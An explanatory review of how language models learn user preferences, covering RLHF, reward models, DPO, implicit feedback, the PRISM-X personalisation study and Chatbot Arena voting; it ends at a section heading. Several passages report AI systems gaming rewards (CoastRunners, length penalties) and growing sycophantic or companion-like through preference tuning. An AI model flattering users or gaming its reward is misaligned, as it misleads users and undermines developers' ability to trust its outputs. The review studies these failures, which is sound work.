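# Learning which answers users prefer: ratings, behaviour and simulated users as feedback for language models

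## How a model learns what users prefer

Preference learning is a late stage of training in which developers adjust a language model towards the answers people prefer. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This alone does not make it a good assistant, because the most likely text after a question on a web page may be another question or a wrong answer. Developers therefore collect preference data, which records which answer a person preferred for a given prompt, and train the model to write more answers of the preferred kind. The best-known version of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

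Researchers first tried RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries. For general assistants, the starting point is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, compare answers to prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later systems have kept most of this method but changed where the judgements come from.

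### From two answers to an updated model

Suppose someone asks a model how to get red wine out of a wool rug, and the model writes two answers. Answer A says in four sentences to blot the stain, use cold water, dab with diluted vinegar and test a hidden corner first. Answer B gives the same advice in six paragraphs. A rater reads both and picks A. The stored record, called a pairwise comparison, contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It doesn't include why the rater chose A or how close the choice was.

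A single ranking produces many such pairs. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.

Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model. They usually make it by replacing the last layer of a language model, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. The reward model is useful because it can score answers that no rater has seen. If it has learned what made A better than B, it can also score advice about coffee on a cotton shirt.

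In the last step nobody judges anything. The policy, which is the language model that writes the answers, receives a fresh set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT) and answers them, and the reward model scores the results. A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A penalty restrains it. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that training pushes up is

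r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model gave it before this stage began. The larger β is, the more it costs the policy to drift from its starting point.

Developers can also use the scores without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, they generate several answers to a prompt, keep the one with the best score, and train the policy to imitate it.

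### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model has to turn choices into scores, and for that it needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid or logistic function, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores have a gap of 0, and σ(0) is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both answers doesn't change it. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

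Training searches for scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each pair the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Suppose the reward model scores answer A 1 point higher than answer B. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chooses B, it is 1.31. The size of the correction equals the probability the model gave to the answer the rater rejected, which is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B. Surprising judgements therefore change the scores most. If many raters judge this pair and 73% of them choose A, the upward and downward corrections cancel at a gap of 1, and the scores settle there.

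*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO replaces r in this loss with β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

### When people mark only one answer

Users of a chatbot seldom see two answers side by side. They see one, and they react to it or they don't. For such data developers train a yes/no classifier, which estimates the probability that an answer will draw a given reaction. Write u for the classifier's raw output, and let s be 1 if the reaction occurred and 0 if it did not. The loss is

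loss = −[ s · log σ(u) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u)) ]

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's social chatbots, uses this loss for signals from users and the Bradley–Terry loss for comparisons by trained annotators.

The classifier is simpler than a pairwise model, but its negative examples are less reliable. The rejected answer in a comparison is a real negative, whereas a user may have liked an answer they didn't react to. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the chance that a user copies an answer as the product of two probabilities: that the user likes it, and that the user copies answers of that sort when they like them. People copy facts into documents but rarely copy friendly chat. If users like 80% of both sorts of answer, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only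 5% of the chatty ones, a classifier that treats "not copied" as "not liked" will give the factual answers 40% and the chatty ones 4%. A policy trained on those scores will become less chatty, even though users like both sorts equally often.

### Ratings, behaviour and stand-ins

Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose, such as a rating, a ranking, a vote or a thumbs-down. Its meaning is fairly clear, but giving it takes effort, so developers either pay for it or get little of it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that paid raters also have to guess what a prompt's writer wanted, because they did not write the prompts themselves. They also say that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to "human values".

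Developers can infer preferences from things users do for other purposes, such as copying an answer, editing it, rephrasing the question or leaving. These behavioural signals, which many papers call implicit feedback, require no extra effort from users, and they can contradict what people report about themselves. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help with a piece of writing. Their choices had almost no correlation with urgency but a fairly strong correlation (0.6) with the effort the writing would take.

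The boundary between explicit and implicit feedback is blurred. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, class a heart on a chatbot's message as an implicit signal. It makes more sense to call feedback explicit whenever the user reacts to a message on purpose, which includes a heart that meant "goodbye" or "thanks" rather than "this answer was correct".

Preference simulators are models that predict or produce the judgements people would give. A simulated annotator stands in for people in general or for a typical paid rater, while a simulated user imitates one particular person or type of person, often through a whole conversation. Simulators are cheap to run and, unlike people, don't tire, but their usefulness depends on how closely their judgements match those of the people they replace.

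### Noise and bias

All of this feedback contains errors. Random errors, called noise, average out as developers collect more data, but systematic errors, called bias, remain.

Random labelling errors weaken the recorded preference between two answers but don't reverse it, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. Suppose a third answer recommends scrubbing the rug with boiling water, and 90% of attentive raters would choose answer A over it. If careless clicking flips 20% of all labels at random, A's recorded share becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. With enough comparisons, a reward model will still learn that raters prefer A.

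Noise in the labels shrinks the gap between the scores a model learns for two answers. If noise lowers a 90% preference to 74%, the corresponding score gap falls from 2.2 to 1.05. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the same effect on real data by randomly swapping labels in a public set of comparisons. With 10% of the labels swapped, the reward models' accuracy at ordering pairs fell by less than one percentage point. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much sooner, halving at 16% swapped labels for a small reward model and at 33% for a larger one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) likewise reports that a reward model stayed close to its noise-free result after a quarter of the labels were randomly corrupted. Such noise rates are plausible. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, about what we would expect if each of them departed from the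 common verdict on one pair in six.

Bias in raters' judgements can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose the shorter of the two rug answers, A, is better by 0.5, so that 62% of raters would choose it on the merits. Suppose also that raters take length as a sign of effort, which adds 1.0 to their judgement of the longer answer. The gap becomes 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and A's share falls to 38%. A thousand comparisons would measure that share to within about 1.5 percentage points, and a hundred thousand to within about 0.15. More data would make the estimate more precise, but the reward model would still rank the worse answer first. The bonus of 1.0 is an invented figure; *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the effect of length in one set of human comparisons as consistent but modest.

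Remedies for noisy labels do not reliably help either. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares flipping labels at random with flipping them depending on length. Once length-dependent flips reached 20% of labels, a training method designed to withstand noise did worse than plain DPO, which has no such protection.

Checking whether raters agree will not expose a bias they share, since a shared bias looks like agreement. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest, for example, that raters who spend their days on distressing material may all begin to reward a certain emotional tone. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not shown that it happens. Their formal point holds either way. Mood shifts that average zero behave like noise, but a persistent shift in one direction carries over into the learned reward.

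### What training does to a biased reward

Training can greatly amplify a bias in the reward. With the penalty described above, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the long and the short rug answer, the long one's reward is higher by the spurious 0.5, and β is 0.1. The odds of the long answer become e^5, or about 148 to 1. The policy will therefore write it more than 99% of the time, although raters chose it only 62% of the time.

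Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this reasoning to a more worrying trait, sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user in ways that make answers less accurate or advice worse. They prove that, under mild training pressure, sycophancy grows when answers that endorse a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. This can easily happen if raters like to hear that they are right. The effect also depends on the starting model. A model that almost never endorses the false belief has few such answers to amplify, so the same difference in reward does the most damage to a model that already sometimes endorses the belief and sometimes corrects it.

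Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward in a way its designers did not intend. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a system trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. The system went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Language models hack rewards through the text they write. Subtracting a known bias from the reward can replace one problem with another. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a penalty for length, the answers got shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Ordinary tests of the reward model would have missed this, because they use a fixed set of answers and the problem was in the new answers that the policy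 had learned to write.

On-policy data is feedback on answers written by the same version of the language model that is being trained. The argument for using it is that a reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those it has been trained on, and each update moves the language model's answers further from them. Nie and colleagues approximate on-policy data by rebuilding part of their training set from recent traffic with each new model.

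To find out whether an update worked, companies run an A/B test, which randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product. Because the assignment is random, a difference in behaviour too large to be luck must come from the version. Meta typically gives each version 10% of traffic and measures for a week. The test doesn't rely on the reward model's scores for the policy, but its value depends on which behaviour the company chooses to measure.

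### Liking, endorsing and benefiting

A recorded choice shows, at best, what someone liked at that moment, and even that evidence is less reliable than it seems. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of answers and then, on some trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They did not notice the swap in 91% of those trials, and some explained why the rejected answer was better.

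What a person likes now can differ from what they would endorse on reflection, and both can differ from what is good for them. Gabriel makes much the same distinctions. Aligning a system with the preferences people reveal through their behaviour is practical because the data exist, but people choose things that harm them, and people who have had little learn to want little. Aligning it with what they would want if they were rational and informed removes some of these mistakes, but requires a correction that no one can derive from the data. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes judging a system by whether the person, looking back, still supports what happened. Well-being, as Gabriel describes it, includes health, security and social relationships, which researchers can study without asking whether an answer pleased the user. Using well-being as the standard would still not settle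 whose interests count when they conflict.

*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) studied how an AI system should explain its assessment of information. The style of explanation that most improved people's accuracy ranked only third in their preferences. A Bradley–Terry model trained on those preferences would have scored it below two styles that improved accuracy less, and those scores would have accurately reflected what people liked.

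Anthropic draws this distinction in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how its model Claude should behave. The document separates a user's immediate desires from their final goals and long-term well-being, and says that helpfulness does not mean "pleasing the user". Long-term well-being is harder to measure than immediate preference. A rater can compare two rug answers in a minute, but the effect of a month of advice on someone's life takes at least a month to appear, and many other things also affect that person's life. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models on users' long-term well-being, accepts that preference learning remains useful but objects that existing approaches to alignment do not train for such well-being at all.

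## Ratings, rankings and bids from the same 530 people

People can show that they prefer an answer by choosing it, ranking it first, rating it highly, offering to pay for it, or replying to it. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, collected all these signals from the same people about the same conversations, so their data show how far the signals agree. They also compared a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings with a model trained to suit each person.

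### The original ratings and the return two years later

The participants came from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from late 2023. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) concentrates on value-laden and controversial subjects. Its 1,500 crowdworkers were born in 75 countries and included samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States, though as a whole they were disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking. Each participant filled in a survey, described in their own words how an AI system should behave, and held about six conversations.

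Participants began each conversation with a message, and up to four models answered it. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to rate at each later turn. This produced 68,371 ratings, each linked to the person who gave it. Most early preference datasets lack that link, so researchers cannot use them to study individual tastes.

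In September 2025, 530 of these people came back. Daily use of language models among them had risen from 5% to 32%. Kirk and colleagues showed them the descriptions they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. When invited to make changes, 47% edited their text, mostly lightly. The 92% agreement is weaker evidence of stable tastes than it seems, because Wu's participants readily defended answers they had actually rejected.

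### Four models, compared blind

Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.
- The prompted model received a description of the participant in its instructions. A random draw decided whether this contained only demographic facts or also a profile that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written from the person's 2023 ratings and conversations. It also decided whether the model had 8 or 70 billion parameters.
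- The pooled model was the generic model after DPO training on all the PRISM ratings together.
- The individual model learned from the same ratings, but with a record of who had given each one.

The individual model learns ten vectors for each participant and processes them before the prompt as if they were ten extra words. Each person's vectors are a weighted blend of ten shared sets, so one person's ratings can also improve the answers for people with similar tastes. Training minimises the average of two DPO losses, one computed with the person's own vectors and the other with a generic set for unknown users.

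Participants went through four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote one opening message, saw four answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and bid for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10.

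The bidding rules gave people a reason to bid honestly. Kirk and colleagues told participants that the researchers would draw one model at random and compare the bid for it with a fixed cost price. Anyone who had bid at least that much would get the subscription at the cost price, and anyone who had bid less would get nothing. A low bid could therefore lose someone a subscription they would have bought at that price, but it could not lower the price. There were no subscriptions to buy, but participants learned this only in the debriefing.

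Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour by recording which model each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. The table compares the other three models with the generic one. A value of ×1.46 means that people chose that model 1.46 times as often as the generic one.

| Measure | Individual model | Pooled model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
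| Favourite opening answer | ×1.46 | ×1.31 | ×0.80 |
| Ranked first after the conversation | ×1.70 | ×1.60 | ×0.80 |
| Rating, 0–100 | +5.8 | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| Weekly bid | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | −$0.22 |
| Received the next message first | ×1.14 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Characters the user wrote | +13 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The models ranked in the same order on all four explicit measures. The poor result for prompting may not apply to commercial assistants, because Kirk and colleagues used small models and did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with stronger models.

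### How far the measures agree

Ratings and bids can agree on average across a group but still differ on one person's favourite. The highest-rated model also received the highest bid in 72.3% of rounds, whereas two random picks among four models would match 25% of the time. Participants gave both ratings and bids with sliders at the end of the same round, so the two measures are not fully independent. Bids also reflect how much a person is inclined to pay for anything. Differences between people accounted for 62% of the variation in bids that model, topic and technical errors did not explain, compared with 23% for ratings.

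Explicit feedback and behaviour agreed in only about 30–39% of rounds. People clearly preferred the pooled model to the generic one, yet they didn't write to it sooner or at greater length. The experiment may understate what behaviour can reveal in an ordinary product, because participants were told to talk to every model enough to form an opinion, which meant writing even to models they disliked.

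Each participant both rated and ranked a set of four conversations, doing one straight after the other, so comparing the two judgements gives a check on noise. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of rounds. Average agreement across the six pairs of models in a round was equivalent to about 4.7 pairs in the same order (a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, of 0.57). Unlike the disagreements among OpenAI's raters, this mismatch cannot come from differences in taste, because the same person made both judgements.

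A simple calculation turns this figure into an error rate. Suppose that a participant has one true favourite in each round, that each measure independently identifies it with probability p, and that errors fall evenly on the other three models. The two measures then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)²/3, which equals 68.8% when p is about 82%, so each measure would miss the favourite in about 18% of rounds. The real error rate could be higher, since people may remember their ranking while they rate and repeat a mistake. In many of the misses, the person probably liked the favourite and the model chosen instead about equally.

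Kirk and colleagues treat self-consistency as the ceiling on how well a language model can simulate one of these participants, a test covered later with other simulated users. Under the simple model above, a simulator could exceed that ceiling. If it always picked the true favourite, it would match a participant's ranking 82% of the time, more often than that person's own ratings do.

People's stated general priorities are another kind of explicit evidence. The 2023 survey asked participants how much they valued seven qualities, such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared these priorities with the ratings that 1,396 of the participants later gave. On average, people who valued a quality more did not give more credit for the text features that Chen and colleagues had chosen to represent it. They did, however,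 favour models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. The first result may therefore be due more to the choice of text features than to people's lack of self-knowledge. For instance, one feature measured factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words.

Specific requests better predicted how much participants valued length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations valued length less in later ones.

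### Longer and warmer answers

In the 2023 ratings, Chen and colleagues found that length was more strongly associated with a high score than any other feature they measured. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.6 points higher, with the model and other measured features held constant. The association appeared even though the PRISM researchers had told the models to stay under 50 words, partly to prevent it. It was weaker, at 1.8 points, when people compared two answers from the same model.

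Training on these ratings made answers longer. The opening answers of the pooled and individual models averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. People preferred longer answers, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being first choice by 1.57, with four traits of style and content held constant. If four answers would each win 25% of the time, making one 100 characters longer raises its share to 34%. The 49 characters that the pooled and individual models added over the generic model would on their own multiply the odds by about 1.25, which is most of the pooled model's advantage.

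Kirk and colleagues repeated their analysis with a correction for answer length. For the first choice, the pooled model's advantage over the generic model fell from ×1.31 to ×1.02, which is indistinguishable from no advantage, and the individual model's fell from ×1.46 to ×1.14. More of the advantage remained in the ratings, where the pooled model's fell from 4.3 points to 2.5 and the individual model's from 5.8 to 3.3. The prompted model's disadvantage in first choices and rankings disappeared, so people had mostly been penalising its short answers.

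The corrected figures measure quality imperfectly. Longer answers may contain more useful information, and the correction removes that benefit along with any bias towards length. Conversation length is also partly a result of preference, because people may keep talking to a model they like. The first choice avoids this second problem because all four opening answers were complete before anyone reacted to them.

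Tuning also changed how the models talked to users. Kirk and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two tuned models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which means acting as a social companion, for example by claiming shared experiences. They also scored 0.46 higher on specificity, which means giving concrete advice that fits the user's situation. GPT-5.4 gave similar scores when it repeated the task, but people might judge these traits differently.

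Users gave higher ratings to answers with more of any of the three traits, even after the length correction. Each extra point of specificity went with 4.9 more rating points, each point of sycophancy with 2.3 and each point of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying these by the amount that tuning changed each trait gives a gain of roughly 2.2 rating points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. Specificity, which is useful, accounts for the largest part of this gain, but flattery and companionship account for a considerable part. These are associations, and the traits often occur together.

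Sycophancy could also build up within a conversation. When users became more flattering or agreeable towards one of the tuned models, it tended to reply more sycophantically, and a sycophantic answer made users slightly more flattering or agreeable at the next turn.

Every judgement in this experiment came from a session of about 52 minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether people would still value these traits after months of use, or whether the traits would do them good. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which sycophancy made people less inclined to help others and relationship-seeking models led to emotional attachment. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, discussed below with reaction buttons, brought sycophancy into a widely used product.

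### The small gain from individual tuning

The individual model did only slightly better than the pooled one. Its average rating was 1.5 points higher, and people bid 10 cents a week more for it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference in first choices was also borderline, and the rankings showed no clear difference. After correcting for length, both models had the same advantage over the generic model in rankings (×1.19).

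Without a correction for technical faults, the individual model's lead over the pooled one would have looked like 4.0 points instead of 1.5. Some answers failed to appear, and server errors affected the pooled model most. A failed opening answer lowered a model's rating by about 56 points and raised its competitors' ratings by about 1.7.

The gain may be small because people largely want the same things, or because the pooled model had already adapted to different users indirectly. People who ask different kinds of questions may also want different kinds of answers, and a model can learn that connection from the prompts alone.

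A third possibility is that people do differ, but that too little can be learned about any one of them from a few conversations. Chen and colleagues found evidence for this in the 2023 ratings. On their scale, people gave an average credit of 0.23 for length, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these values follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would favour the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. But those people are hard to identify. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated that person's tastes from each, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02.

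They also tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher in a conversation the prediction model had not seen. A simple model with no personal information was right 65.8% of the time. The most helpful personal information improved this by 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model of everyone's ratings, again with no personal information, improved it by 1.11 points. With around six conversations per user, improving the shared model helps more than adding personal information, though longer histories might change that.

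### How one score combines people who disagree

A pooled model that does well on average may still serve some users badly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a single Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to people with different tastes ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule orders options by how often they beat the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

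Suppose 60 users rank three answers A, B, C and 40 users rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, for an average of 0.7. C beats A in 40% and never beats B, for an average of 0.2. The reward model puts B first, although 60% of users prefer A to B.

This happens because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. In the example, the best fit gives B a score of 1.55, A a score of 1.24 and C a score of 0. According to these scores, 58% of users prefer B to A, but only 40% do. No set of three scores can reproduce these choices, and B scores higher than A because every user prefers B to C.

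Ranking B first may be reasonable, since everyone puts B first or second, while 40 people put A last. The rule is more troubling when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose that mentioning the grants reduces the benefit to 80% of users by 1 unit each and increases it for the other 20% by 10 units each. The average benefit rises by 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grants out, so the reward model learns to omit them.

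Comparisons do not record how strongly people feel, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover an answer's average benefit from comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model still ranks answers correctly by average benefit if the differences between users act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Ratings and bids carry some information about strength of preference, though people use rating scales differently and some can afford to bid more. The pooled and individual models did not use this information directly, because DPO trains only on which answer won.

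Borda count also rewards dishonesty. In the example, the 60 users who like A best could falsely claim to prefer C to B. The average win rates would become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and A would win. Users who know how a company combines their feedback could do the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree or that rating instructions may conflict. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Given prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A version that ranked answers by the low end of their predicted range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness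 fell by only two percentage points.

### What data people are willing to give

Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate six ways of collecting data that a model could use to adapt to them, based on usefulness, comfort and the control they would keep. Active methods, in which people write instructions or rate answers, averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for passive methods, which draw on demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physical reactions. Tracking facial expressions and eye movements with a camera was the least popular, about 40 points below written instructions.

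Full chat history scored best among the passive methods, about 12 points below written instructions. People thought it would be useful, but they felt less comfortable with it and less in control. The respondents had returned for a second study built around rating answers, so they may be unusually willing to give ratings.

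## Public votes between two anonymous answers: Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena collects comparisons from volunteers on a free public website. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company called LMArena, which was renamed Arena in January 2026. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users, who had contributed over 82 million votes. The company also sells evaluation services, and its customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks.

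A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, so visitors can't favour a well-known model because of its name.

### From votes to scores

Arena fits the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, giving one score to each language model instead of one to each answer. It reports the scores on a scale borrowed from chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

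P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B)/400))

A lead of 100 points predicts that A will win 64% of the votes that name a winner, and a lead of 15 points predicts 52%. The top of the leaderboard is usually this close. In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, give or take 5, and the whole top ten scored above 1492, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, can be enough to reorder models that are so close together.

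A single score per model also predicts votes between closely related models poorly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' scores implied, probably because voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ. A developer who compares an old and a new version by their leaderboard scores will therefore tend to underestimate how consistently voters prefer the better one.

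### Votes as training data

Each vote for A or B is also a pairwise comparison, so developers can use it to train a reward model or use it directly in DPO. Under a March 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, gave developers who tested unreleased models the models' ratings and samples of up to 20% of the votes. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still provide for sharing conversation data from such tests to help developers improve their models. Some of the data is also public, including one release of 140,000 conversations.

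A "both are bad" vote judges the answers against the voter's own standard rather than against each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address, and after they controlled for the difficulty and language of the prompts. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Choices between two answers therefore seem more consistent over time than judgements of whether an answer is good enough. A developer who trains on "both are bad" votes from different years would be mixing different standards.

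### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters are self-selected and write their own prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that they are disproportionately software developers. One released set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out questions about long documents. A model that wins on Arena may suit people who test chatbots for fun better than it suits a hospital's administrative staff.

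The mix of prompts also changes. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44% between April 2023 and January 2025. This creates a problem when Arena retires a model, because the model's old votes stay in the calculation but it is never tested on the new prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one model halfway through changed how the others ranked.

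The mix of prompts changed again in May 2026. Arena had been turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and it began to count those votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The prompts in these chats were longer and harder, and more of them involved coding. Voters also favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena estimates both effects and subtracts them from the scores.

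### Answers that voters cannot check

People often ask questions because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether an answer is true. In *Chatbot Arena*, which introduced the site's methods, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that visitors' votes agreed well with expert raters' votes. This is evidence against careless voting, but experts can also miss errors when they judge quickly. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare machine-generated answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

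Readers can see an answer's length and layout at a glance. Both are also easy to measure, so the site's operators corrected for them first.

### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced "style control", which estimates how much length and formatting contribute to a win and removes that contribution from the ranking.

The calculation starts with the ordinary fit, in which the log-odds that A beats B equal the difference between their two scores. For each vote, LMSYS then measures how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. It divides each difference by the total for the two answers. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 500 gives a length difference of 20/1020, or 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 20/60, or 0.33. After rescaling these values to a common unit, LMSYS adds them to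 the equation:

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β is a model's score before conversion to the chess scale, each z is one of the four style differences, and each γ is the weight of that difference. The computer fits the β and γ values together, and the leaderboard ranks models by β alone.

The fit can separate the effect of a model from the effect of its style because each model's style varies from answer to answer. If two models are compared a thousand times, the first will write the longer answer in some comparisons and the shorter one in others. If it wins more often when its answer is longer, the fit attributes that difference to length.

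Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249. One extra unit of relative length multiplied the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28, which would raise an even chance of winning to 56%. The weights for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031, so one extra unit of any of these raised the odds by only 2–3%. The table gives some models' ranks before and after the correction.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
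|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than correcting for length alone, even though length had the larger weight. Long answers usually contain more lists and headings, so when length is left out of the equation, the formatting terms pick up part of its effect, and the weight for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111.

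LMSYS acknowledged that these are only correlations. Like Kirk and colleagues' length correction, style control may therefore remove some real quality along with the bias. For example, a model that works through a maths problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to get it right.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested whether the correction helps, using about 127,000 votes from a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. They corrected for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable associations with winning. The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and one of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss-120b, fell 48 places. Yet comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no evidence that the corrected ranking measured ability better than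 the raw one. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. This is sensible, because a reader who likes well-formatted answers has no reason to prefer the corrected one.

Style control can only remove the effects of features it measures. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and a five-step scale of tone, from very negative to very positive. Flattery is harder to measure, because the same praise may be deserved for one user's essay and flattery for another's. Confident errors are harder still, because counting confident phrases would penalise correct answers as well as wrong ones. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the truth, which the voter lacked.

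The correction also applies only to the leaderboard. The votes are unchanged, so a developer who trains on them will give the model the same bias toward longer answers unless the training includes its own correction.

### The Llama 4 dispute

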